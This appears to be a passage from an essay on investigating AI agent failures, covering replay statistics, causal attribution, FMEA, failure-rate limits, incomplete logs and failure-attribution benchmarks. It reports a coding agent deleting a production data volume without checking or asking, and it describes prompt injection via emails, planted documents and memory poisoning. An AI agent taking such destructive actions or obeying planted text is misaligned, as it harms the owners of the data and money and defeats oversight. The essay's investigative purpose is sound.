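| 1 run in 100 | 299 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The same arithmetic applies when no replay fails. If the true failure rate were above about 3/*n*, *n* replays would produce at least one failure at least 95 per cent of the time. The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Zero failures in 1,000 replays therefore suggest a rate below about 3 in 1,000. For a retailer whose agent handles 50,000 similar requests a month, that could still mean up to about 150 failures a month.

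These figures apply only if the replays reproduce the conditions that mattered. An AECL engineer could have typed slowly 3,000 times without seeing Malfunction 54, then applied the formula and been falsely confident in the result. The investigator also has to decide in advance what counts as the same failure. If the PocketOS agent deletes a different volume in one replay and asks permission to delete in another, an investigator who decides afterwards which of these to count can make the rate look high or low.

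The failure rate across replays helps the investigator find the cause. If replays from the saved context window fail nearly every time, something in that context is probably causing the failure, and the investigator should look there. If only one replay in 2,000 fails, the failure looks more like chance in the model's sampling, and it is more useful to ask why the retailer let a payment depend on a process that was bound to fail eventually.

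### Removing the suspected cause

Once the failure recurs often enough to count, the investigator can remove a suspected cause and count again. Suppose the retailer's system prompt contains the sentence "Resolve refunds without asking the customer further questions". In 1,000 replays with the sentence the agent pays the wrong person 12 times, and in 1,000 without it only twice. The share of failures attributable to the sentence is:

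(12 − 2) / 12 = 83%

Epidemiologists use this calculation to estimate how many cases of a disease among exposed people are due to the exposure. Lawyers call it the probability of causation. Without the sentence, only 2 runs in 1,000 fail, so at most 2 of the 12 failures would have happened anyway, and at least 10, or 83 per cent, would not have happened without it. If the sentence also prevents some failures, fewer than 2 of the 12 would have happened anyway, and the true share is higher than 83 per cent.

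The calculation assumes that the sentence is the only difference between the two sets of runs. Deleting it also shortens the prompt, which could itself affect the results, so replacing it with a neutral sentence of similar length makes a better comparison. Alternating runs with and without the sentence is safer than running one set on Monday and the other on Tuesday, because an unannounced update in between would look like an effect of the sentence. The replays must also resemble the incident. If the original context contained two customers with the same name and the replays contain only one, the 83 per cent figure applies to a different situation.

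Chance also matters when the counts are this small. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range of about 26 to 96 per cent for these figures, which is too wide to establish in a civil court whether the sentence more likely than not made the difference. With ten times as many runs and the same rates, 120 failures against 20, the range narrows to about 73 to 90 per cent. An investigator who tries twenty sentences should expect one or two to look important by chance, and should retest those on fresh runs.

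Even a precise figure gives only the probability that the stranger's £9,000 depended on that sentence, and no number of replays can show whether it did. The 83 per cent is also not a share of the blame, because figures calculated this way can add up to more than 100. The harm at PocketOS needed all four conditions, so each would score 100 per cent, for a total of 400.

### Replaying an agent

A chatbot's answer comes from one context window, but an agent alternates between model and tools for perhaps hundreds of steps. The usual way to replay an agent's run is to record every tool's reply during the original run and feed the recordings back, so that the agent reads the same files and search results without affecting real systems. Some software for building agents also saves a checkpoint after each step, so a developer can restart from there. Gruber and Hilgert have released a free tool for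 OpenClaw that extracts and links the relevant files, though an investigator would still have to reconstruct the context window.

A recording has no reply to a request the agent didn't make in the original run. If the PocketOS agent asked Railway for a list of volumes during a replay, there would be no recorded reply, because by its own account it had not checked the first time. The investigator could stop there and count the run as one without a deletion, or build a stand-in for Railway that gives plausible replies. The result would then depend partly on how well the stand-in imitated Railway. Connecting the agent to the real service would be reckless, since a replay that reproduced the failure would delete the data again.

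One way around this is to replay a single decision. The investigator gives the model the context window from just before the delete command and records what it writes next, without executing it. Each replay takes seconds, so the investigator can run thousands. The decisive mistake may have come much earlier, however, so the investigator can also start replays from progressively earlier points. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent issues the delete command in 90 of 100 replays that start after it has found the token, but in only 3 of 100 that start before it opens the file containing the token. The investigator would then examine that file, and ask why it was there, before looking for anything unusual in the final step.

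Most companies can replay an incident only on their own part of the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note this limit for companies that deploy somebody else's model. PocketOS could restore its code and prompts to their state on 24 April, but not Railway's servers or Cursor's and Anthropic's software. A bank will not reverse its ledger for an experiment either, and an email an agent has sent will already have changed what its recipient does next.

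## Can failure mode analysis work without stable failure rates?

A replay rate describes one preserved situation. If the refund agent pays the wrong person in 12 of 1,000 replays, the retailer knows how often the agent makes that mistake when two customers share a name, but not how many wrong refunds to expect in an ordinary month. An FMEA needs the monthly figure, or something like it, because each failure mode's priority depends partly on how often it happens.

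### Multiplying ranks

The car industry traditionally prioritized failure modes by risk priority number. In the method that *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) describes, analysts rank each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection rank means that later tests will probably miss the fault. Analysts multiply the three ranks to get a number between 1 and 1,000, and the team works on the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

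Suppose the retailer's analyst fills in two rows, with invented ranks:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds the wrong customer | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Agent quotes an old returns policy | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

Both rows score 90, but which failure the retailer should fix first depends on how much each step up the occurrence scale raises the frequency. Say a wrong refund costs £9,000 and a wrong policy costs £10. If each step doubles the frequency, wrong policies are 16 times as common as wrong refunds and cost the retailer £160 for every £9,000 it loses in refunds, so it should fix the refunds first. If each step multiplies the frequency by ten, wrong policies are 10,000 times as common and cost £100,000 for every £9,000 lost in refunds, so it should fix the policies first.

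Ranks have an order but no fixed distance between them, so even adding them is meaningless, as Quality Digest points out. Multiplying them also requires a scale on which an occurrence of 6 is three times an occurrence of 2. The product is also sensitive to small disagreements. If a colleague ranks the occurrence of wrong refunds at 3 instead of 2, that row rises from 90 to 135, while raising its severity from 9 to the maximum of 10 adds only 10 points. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* concludes that the method is "seriously flawed", although it is easy to apply. In 2019 a joint handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the number with an "action priority", which rates the need for action as high, medium or low.

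### A formula that uses rates

The US Department of Defense avoided ranks in its 1980 standard for this kind of analysis, MIL-STD-1629A, at least where engineers had data. It gives each failure mode a criticality number:

*C* = β × α × λ × *t*

Here λ is the part's failure rate and *t* is its operating time. The mode ratio α is the share of the part's failures that take this particular form, and the effect probability β is the chance that such a failure leads to the loss in question. Take a valve that fails twice per million hours. If 30 per cent of its failures leave it stuck open, and half of those cause an accident, then over 10,000 hours:

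0.5 × 0.3 × 0.000002 × 10,000 = 0.003

A plant that ran 1,000 such valves for that long could expect about three accidents from valves sticking open. A failure mode that scored 0.006 would be twice as bad, whereas a failure mode with a risk priority number of 180 is not necessarily twice as bad as one with a risk priority number of 90.

A worked example in the standard shows where λ comes from. The analyst looks up an electronic part in a handbook, finds a base rate of 0.10 failures per million hours, and multiplies it by 1.5 for the application, 40 for the environment and 1.2 for quality to get a λ of 7.2 failures per million hours. With an effect probability of 0.5 and a mission of one hour, a failure mode with a ratio of 0.3 contributes 1.08 expected losses per million missions and another with a ratio of 0.2 contributes 0.72, for a total of 1.80. Most of that total comes from the factor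 of 40, which engineers could choose because they had watched similar parts in similar surroundings, whereas the analyst of a refund agent has no such handbook.

Even for hardware, the standard treats the results as a guide to relative priorities, because β is the analyst's judgement. It also lets analysts without failure rates sort failure modes into five levels, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". A mode is "frequent" if it accounts for more than a fifth of the item's own probability of failure, so a part that almost never fails can still have a "frequent" mode. The standard states that it "does not apply to software".

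### Why the rate keeps moving

The retailer could estimate β for its agent from the share of wrong payments that the filter and reviewer let through, and α by sorting past failures into kinds, but λ is unstable.

Failure rates are unstable partly because the product changes while people use it. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 was about twenty times as common at its peak as when it began, with no change in the model's name. A monthly average would have been wrong for both the good days and the bad ones. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, warns that a new model version or a changed setting can break behaviour that had been stable.

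The same product also fails at different rates in different environments. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that software's reliability is defined only for a particular environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody could say what makes an environment stressful for software. Similarly, a retailer that extends its agent from refunds to warranty claims has no multiplier like the factor of 40 to convert its failure rate on refunds into one for warranty claims.

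Attackers make past frequencies an even poorer guide, because they choose how often to attack and try another method when a developer blocks one. How often an email like the one in EchoLeak reached Copilot would have depended on how many an attacker sent, which no test of Copilot could have measured. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider conventional probabilistic analysis impractical for systems built on language models, particularly against opponents who adapt.

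Copies of a model version also don't fail independently. They have the same weights, so an input that makes one fail will often make them all fail. Having a different model check the first one's work should help, but perhaps by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* works through a case in which three separately written programs vote on each decision. Each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two of them will be wrong together about once in 100 million hours. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the rate could be as high as about once in 100 hours.

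John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 separately written versions of a program on the same million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are hard for everyone, which would cause shared failures even if no programmer copied another. Two customers with the same name could well be such an input for both the agent and a checking model.

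Public collections such as the AI Incident Database count reports of harm but not the number of uses, so analysts can't calculate failure rates from them alone. If reports of wrong refunds doubled in a year when shops used refund agents four times as much, the rate per refund would have halved, provided people reported as readily as before. Anyone who saw only the reports would think the agents had become more dangerous.

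### How much testing a low rate needs

Even if a program and its use never changed, testing could not establish a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for critical aircraft software, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. One failure would also be too few for a good estimate.

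Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could do better by fixing each bug they find and projecting the improvement forward. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after testers had removed one bug to less than 0.08 per cent after six. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the bugs that cause the most failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

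They also worked out what a clean record is worth to someone with no other evidence. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

So 1,000 hours without failure give an even chance of another 1,000, and only a one in ten chance of another 9,000. These figures assume complete ignorance at the start, but the team may have built good software before. Littlewood and Strigini also considered that case. If a team's method has met the target on all *n* previous products, and there is no other evidence, the probability that it does so again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give a probability of 92 per cent, which is respectable but leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product misses the target.

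The difficulty remains. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing of software but acknowledges that such tests can rarely demonstrate extremely high reliability.

These results do not apply to every AI product, however, because millions of years of testing are necessary only when failures have to be extraordinarily rare. If the refund agent pays the wrong person once in 1,000 refunds and handles 50,000 a month, it makes about 50 mistakes a month, and the retailer can count them if customers complain. But the retailer cannot assume that last month's count still holds. Butler and Finelli's arithmetic relies on a constant probability of failure per input, and they note that a changing one would need even more testing. A company can often measure the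 failure rate of an ordinary chatbot or agent well enough, but the measurement goes out of date with the next update.

### Crashes per mile

Automated vehicles come closest to having failure rates that an engineer would recognise. American companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, and at least one of them publishes its mileage. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares them with human drivers on similar roads in the same cities:

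| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The rate for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, where the benchmark would predict 58. The usual 95 per cent range for a count of three extends only to about nine, so chance can't explain the gap.

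The comparison could still be unfair, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, while Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Waymo raised the human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for this. Even without the adjustment, its cars would have about 74 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers, instead of 82 per cent. Crash rates also depend on the environment. The human benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

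The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research organisation, published an independent study in July 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it used 736 crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. The researchers read the descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22 per cent of the total. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The reduction for crashes with injuries was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure for a longer period.

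AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent below it in San Francisco, but 4 per cent above it in Austin. The Austin figure is partly due to a small sample, since the whole study implies only about 64 Waymo crashes. Waymo's later data for Austin show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, though injury crashes are a different measure.

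IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. The study illustrates one weakness, since its crash data came from NHTSA but its driverless mileage had to come from Waymo. An outside researcher could check another company's crash rate only if that company also shared its mileage.

These figures are good, but they are of limited use to someone investigating a particular crash. They average over all the software versions Waymo ran during those miles, including versions from before and after the school bus recall of December 2025. They also count crashes rather than failure modes. The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but a rear-end collision can follow from a missed object, a wrong prediction or late braking.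 The crash rate also leaves out cases where a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. In the military formula, the public therefore has a fair estimate of λ for crashes as a whole, but very little data for estimating α.

### FMEA for machine learning

Researchers have adapted FMEA to machine learning anyway, mostly by changing what goes into the table. *FMEA-AI* (Li and Chignell, 2022) adds the groups of users whom each failure affects, so that the analyst can compare the risk to different people. This could matter for the refund agent, because name mix-ups would mainly affect customers with common names, and a single severity rank would hide that. The method still calculates a risk for each failure mode, so the doubts about arithmetic on ranks probably apply to it too.

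To find out whether practitioners would use such methods, Rismani and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people in industry for *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*. They asked how the interviewees managed social and ethical risks, and collected their first reactions to FMEA and to STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance. They concluded that both methods could provide a suitable structure, but that teams would struggle to fit them into the fast pace of machine learning work. First reactions are weak evidence of how well a method works, so in *Beyond the ML Model*, from the same year, they applied both methods to text-to-image models, covering data preparation, the combination of the model with others, and its use. They found many possible failures in the interactions between models, users and development teams, even with little information about the model itself. This is encouraging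 for outside investigators, who often lack that information.

The *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published by Microsoft's red team in 2025, separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make worse. One of its examples is memory poisoning, in which an attacker's email gets an assistant to store an instruction that it obeys later. An investigator who knew of this failure mode would examine the agent's memory files from before the day of the accident as well as that day's messages.

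Vinay, also at Microsoft, lists fifteen failure modes in three groups. Five concern the model's reasoning, such as contradicting itself. Five concern its input, such as an ambiguous request or the loss of earlier conversation. The other five concern the surrounding system, and include calls to tools that do not exist and outputs that break a business's rules. The most useful part for an investigator is Vinay's observation that engineers tend to blame the model's reasoning when the request was ambiguous, and the model when an outside tool has failed. None of the fifteen entries covers the managers who set a payment limit or a change of version, although Vinay discusses version changes elsewhere.

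None of these works measured whether teams that made such a table later had fewer accidents. They show that people can fill one in for an AI system, and that doing so reveals failures worth considering.

### Choosing remedies without probabilities

Conventional risk analysis multiplies the frequency of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results. Gutfraind and Bier argue that for systems built on language models, nobody can list all the harms, let alone estimate how often each will occur. They propose instead using more than 100 strategies that don't require probabilities, drawn from fields such as nuclear engineering and medicine. These include safety margins, several different filters in a row, and designs that hand control to a person when something looks wrong.

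The best argument for this approach is that many decisions don't depend on the failure rate. Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes permanent causes little inconvenience for most customers, so it would be worth having whether agents deleted the wrong data once in 1,000 jobs or once in a million. Similarly, in STPA the analyst asks which control is missing rather than how often its absence will matter.

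There is little evidence that the strategies improve real systems. Gutfraind and Bier report one earlier study, which went through the whole catalogue looking for ways to reduce false statements by a deployed question-answering system. The study rated 15 per cent of the strategies as highly promising and new to the project, while the developers had already considered or adopted another 31 per cent. Gutfraind had compiled the catalogue and co-wrote the study, and strategies rated as promising may not reduce errors in practice. Ignoring frequency altogether is also a problem in principle, because a company that can afford only five of 100 remedies has to choose among them, and would be treating a weekly failure like one that may never happen. Gutfraind and Bier accept this, and expect analysts to shift towards probabilities as data accumulate. Until then, a rough order-of-magnitude estimate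 of frequency is often enough to make the choice, and is easier to defend than a score of 90.

### Reading the table after an accident

Once an accident has happened, the investigator can take the failure seriously without knowing how likely it was. An old FMEA is then useful as a list of hypotheses. Each row gives a possible mechanism and, if the analyst did the job well, its detectable signs. If the company never made its own FMEA, a general list such as Vinay's can serve, and having one makes it harder to settle on the first explanation that fits.

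The table also shows what people had foreseen. PocketOS has published no FMEA, but an investigator could assemble a similar list from what each company had written or built before 24 April 2026:

| Failure mode | Sign that someone had foreseen it |
|---|---|
| Model takes risky actions without asking | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 warned of this |
| Agent runs a destructive command | Cursor's documentation said the product could stop such commands |
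| Token permits more than its owner intends | Railway let customers limit a token to one project and environment, according to Abdelwahab |
| Deletion takes effect at once | Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it |
| Backups go with the volume | Railway's documentation said they would |

Someone had anticipated the failure in each row, but that knowledge was spread across three companies. Judging by the public statements, nobody had asked what would happen if all the failures occurred within the same nine seconds. An ordinary FMEA might not have prompted that question, since analysts usually consider one failure at a time.

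Investigators should be careful about inferring too much from such a list. Any warning looks pointed in hindsight, and a table with 500 rows will contain almost everything, so an entry doesn't show that anyone worried about it. The priority column can help, even if its arithmetic is unsound. A risk priority number of 12 beside "agent deletes live data" would be good evidence of what the team believed when it released the agent, though weak evidence of the true risk. The investigator could then ask what the team had based the occurrence rank on, and whether anyone had revised it after the model changed.

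## What can be concluded when logs are incomplete?

An old FMEA gives an investigator a list of possible causes, but ruling any of them out usually requires a log. When part of the log is missing, the investigator needs to find out why, because the reason affects how much they can conclude from the remaining evidence.

### Why records are missing

Some records are missing because the system never saves them. OpenClaw, for example, does not save the context window, whether a run goes well or badly, so the lack of a copy doesn't favour one explanation of an accident over another.

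Other records have expired. If a rule deletes every log after 30 days, regardless of content, the surviving logs will over-represent failures that people notice quickly. A customer who is missing £9,000 complains within days, while an outdated returns policy may mislead people for months. Anyone who counts causes from the surviving logs will underestimate those behind failures that take longer to notice.

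A company may also refuse to hand over a record, perhaps because it contains trade secrets or other customers' messages. This gap is often the easiest to close, since a court order or confidentiality agreement may be enough. Until then, the company chooses which parts other people see. For example, the video that Cruise gave the police after the San Francisco crash did not include the dragging.

An altered record can do more damage than a missing one, because an investigator who trusts it will be confident in a wrong conclusion. The alteration may be innocent, as when an employee corrects a supplier's entry after a complaint. A hash taken at the time of the accident would reveal the change but not restore the original.

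A complete and unaltered log can still mislead if the system under suspicion wrote it. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, starts from the assumption that the record "is produced by the suspects". A hash can show that nobody changed an entry later, but it can't show that the entry was true or that the agent recorded everything it did. The investigator needs a record from someone else, such as the bank that carried out a payment.

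### Missing at random, or for a reason

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments and sends 20 of them to the wrong account, a failure rate of 2 per cent. If a disk fault destroys a random tenth of the logs, the investigator should find about 18 wrong payments among the remaining 900, which is still 2 per cent. Losing logs at random makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

Suppose instead that an overloaded server caused the mistakes and also stopped the logging in half of those cases. The investigator finds 10 wrong payments among 990 and reports a rate of 1 per cent. Although only 10 logs are missing this time, instead of 100, the reported rate is half the true one. Collecting more logs from the same server won't correct the error.

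An independent list of events can show whether missing logs are connected with the failure. For example, a bank statement includes every payment, whether or not the agent logged it. If nearly all the ordinary payments have logs and half of the disputed ones don't, the missing logs are probably connected with the failure.

### A payment to the wrong account

In another invented case, a small publisher's AI agent pays a printer's invoice into a stranger's bank account. The agent had retrieved a document about the printer from a shared folder, and that document has since disappeared. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that either someone planted text in the document that misled the agent or the model made a mistake on its own, but not both.

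The investigator starts with a 30 per cent chance of planted text, judging from similar cases. The surviving log shows that the agent paid straight after retrieving the document. Suppose agents misled by planted text do this 90 per cent of the time, and agents making an ordinary mistake do it 30 per cent of the time. Out of 100 cases, 30 would involve planted text, and 27 of those would show an immediate payment. The other 70 would be ordinary mistakes, and 21 of those would show one. Planted text therefore accounts for 27 of the 48 immediate payments:

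(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 = 56%

The missing document would have nearly settled whether planted text caused the payment. Suppose a careful reader would find planted text 95 per cent of the time if it had caused the payment, and would find something that looked like it 1 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Starting from 56 per cent, the same calculation puts the probability that planted text caused the payment at 99 per cent if the reader finds such text and 6 per cent if not. The average of those two results, weighted by how likely each was, is 56 per cent, so the investigator has to stay at that figure if the document disappeared for an unrelated reason.

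But whoever planted the text would have had a reason to want the document gone. Suppose such a document disappears 40 per cent of the time after an attack and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. Its disappearance is then evidence too:

(0.5625 × 0.4) / (0.5625 × 0.4 + 0.4375 × 0.1) = 84%

| Evidence | Chance if text was planted | Chance if the model erred | Probability of planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
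| None yet | – | – | 30% |
| Payment straight after retrieval | 0.9 | 0.3 | 56% |
| Then: document survives, planted text found | 0.95 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Or: document survives, nothing found | 0.05 | 0.99 | 6% |
| Or: document lost for an unrelated reason | Equal | Equal | 56% |
| Or: document lost, more often after attacks | 0.4 | 0.1 | 84% |

All of these inputs are assumptions. The investigator could estimate the 0.9 and 0.3 by replaying the agent with and without planted text in stand-in documents. The starting figure is harder to check because nobody has a stable rate for such attacks. If it were 10 per cent, the final answer would be 57 per cent instead of 84, and if it were 50 per cent, the answer would be 92.

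The figures for the loss are the most doubtful, and the result depends heavily on them. A malfunctioning agent might have overwritten the document, in which case the loss could be more likely after an ordinary mistake. Swapping the 0.4 and 0.1 gives 24 per cent. An investigator who can't say why the document disappeared should therefore report a range of roughly 24 to 84 per cent, which leaves the cause unknown. Asking who could delete files from the folder is a better way to narrow that range than refining the arithmetic.

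### Finding the decisive step

The calculation also assumes that an investigator can interpret whatever logs survive. Researchers have tested how well language models do this, mostly on multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles work on one task. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), one agent's code correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. Another agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carries through to the final answer. A good diagnosis traces the failure to the misreading rather than to the final answer.

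Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent and which step caused a failure, contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a combined total of about 84 hours labelling the logs. Each was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels, and they settled those by discussion. The best automated results in 2025 were 53.5 per cent accuracy for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step.

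Results had improved considerably by October 2026. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace information backward from the wrong answer, pick up to four suspicious steps and use a model to assess whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. On the 58 logs from a hand-designed system, this method identified the right agent in 74.1 per cent of cases and the right step in 32.8 per cent. On the 126 logs from automatically generated systems, the figures were 66.7 and 50.0 per cent.

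Guo and colleagues instead examined how each agent uses information from earlier steps. They named the right step in 31.0 per cent of the hand-designed system's logs and 54.0 per cent of the others. The hand-designed system has only 58 logs, so the difference between 31.0 and 32.8 per cent is a single log, and neither method is clearly better on that system.

Methods score much higher on failures that researchers caused on purpose. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers built Who&When Pro by inserting an error into each of thousands of successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed, so they know where each failure began. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program on such runs, and it found the exact step in 90.9 per cent of them. On natural failures from another benchmark, TraceElephant, the same method found the exact step in 27.1 per cent of cases, even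 after training on examples from that benchmark.

The inserted errors may simply be easy to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a simple word-counting program picked out 95 to 100 per cent of the inserted errors in two of the systems in Who&When Pro. Those two systems supply more than half of the benchmark's text runs. The program read each step of the agent's reasoning separately, so it could not have checked a claim against earlier evidence. In one of the systems, the recorded reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning identified the error 99.7 per cent of the time.

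Xu and Gao trained models on that system's labels. The models scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Duan and colleagues also rely on word patterns, so their 90.9 per cent result may partly reflect the same cues. Results on natural failures are a better guide for accident investigators.

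### How much do missing inputs matter?

Who&When's logs are incomplete because they contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that without the missing inputs, developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21 per cent of Who&When's cases. They built TraceElephant to measure the difference those inputs make. It has 220 natural failures from three systems, with the full instructions, inputs, outputs and tool records for each step.

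An AI agent that could search the complete records identified the right component in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. With only the outputs, the figures fell to about 54 and 17 per cent. Missing inputs therefore reduced accuracy proportionally more for the step than for the component. When the agent could also rerun the system from a suspected step, it identified the right step in 33.3 per cent of cases.

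Those figures are for tests in which the AI agent was given the correct answer to the original task. An accident investigator usually knows the right outcome too, such as which account should have received the money, although providing the answer would be cheating in some settings. Without the correct answer, the agent's step accuracy on full records fell to 26.1 per cent.

Errors near the start of a long run were the hardest to find. In one of the three systems, the AI agent found the faulty step in only 8 per cent of cases when the error was in the first third of the run, compared with 52 per cent when it was in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until it causes a later failure.

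The two benchmarks can also label different steps as the decisive error in the same failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Who&When labels the invention as the decisive error, because correcting it would have saved the task, while TraceElephant labels the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several defensible causes and that models look worse than they are when a benchmark accepts only one. That is fair, and Leveson would probably agree, but it doesn't account for every wrong answer, since some steps that models pick have nothing to do with the failure.

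### Thinning the logs on purpose

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, removed selected information from logs to see which information a diagnosis depends on. They generated 216 faulty runs and 96 fault-free runs in a simulated workflow. In a faulty run, one component selects a reference to the wrong record. Several steps later, another component follows the reference and updates that record without an error message. A final check then reports the mismatch. The publisher's payment could easily have gone wrong in this way.

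Five language models had to detect whether a fault had occurred and identify where it began. With the full logs, they identified the right step in 33.8 to 97.2 per cent of the faulty runs, depending on the model. With only metadata, such as the type, status and order of events, they still detected almost every fault but identified the right step at most 0.5 per cent of the time. About 98 per cent of their answers pointed to the later update of the wrong record. A company that monitors only errors and statuses could therefore know that its agent had failed but be unable to find out why.

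A second experiment, on part of the same collection, removed one kind of information at a time:

| Removed from the log | Right step named, range across five models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3–100% |
| What each component selected | 0% |
| Where information came from and what references stood for | 9.0–66.0% |
| Tool inputs, results and changes to stored data | 81.2–100% |

The zero is partly a result of the design, because Zhu and Pu built the faults in pairs that look identical once the selections are gone. Even a perfect investigator could only have guessed between two origins. But the effect also appeared in natural failures. When they hid the content of TraceElephant's logs, the models' step accuracy fell to zero from a range of 9.6 to 24.3 per cent.

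More detail does not always help. Four of the five models did as well or better without the tool inputs and results, perhaps because later details obscured the origin of the failure. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that filtering out irrelevant steps beforehand raised one method's step accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, to 50.0 per cent. An investigator who can obtain only a few records should probably request the agent's choices and the sources behind them before a complete list of errors.

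Zhu and Pu also tested whether the models would report that the evidence was insufficient. They gave the models logs that fitted two origins equally well and instructed them to say so in such cases. When the logs were sparse, no model named a single origin. When the logs were detailed but lacked the deciding item, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 87.5 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one every time.

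Telling the models to rule out other possible origins before answering reduced the first three figures to 0, 13.9 and 38.9 per cent, but made no difference to the other two models. The instruction also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer more often when the evidence was sufficient. Human investigators may well have the same weakness, since a large amount of evidence feels conclusive. They should ask whether any given log would look different if the failure had a different origin.

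### How to state a partial finding

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposes a way to report uncertain causes for entries in the AI Incident Database. An analyst labels each conclusion "known" if it is nearly certain and "potential" if it is more likely than average. The analyst also attaches the supporting passage from the news report and a written explanation, so readers can check the reasoning.

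In their first 41 incidents, 48.68 per cent of the labels were "known" and 51.32 per cent were "potential". The labels covered each system's purpose, how it worked and why it failed. An outsider can nearly always tell what a system was for, so the share of failure causes labelled "known" was probably below 48.68 per cent.

In the publisher's case, planted text would be a "potential" cause at both 56 and 84 per cent and a "known" cause at 99. The labels are easy to understand, but they don't show the large difference between 56 and 84 per cent. Analysts also consult the labels on similar past incidents when assessing a new one, so an early guess could gain support because later analysts repeat it. The written explanations make such repeated guesses easier to catch.

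Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade confidence in each claim separately, based on the investigator's access, so one report can combine high-confidence and low-confidence findings. They also want the report to list the evidence that the investigator could not obtain. This list helps a reader see which claim a new document might change.

The amount of access an investigator has is a poor guide to how confident they can be, though. If the publisher had kept a copy of the document, it could have been 99 per cent confident without seeing the model's weights.

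Sardianos and colleagues grade findings by how the evidence was recorded and tested:

| Tier | Evidence | What the investigator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed log from one independent recorder, with checks for changes and gaps | What the log recorded, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | The same, plus replays showing what difference each suspected cause made | A cause |
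| E3 | The same, confirmed by independent recorders in separate organisations | Which person or organisation was responsible |

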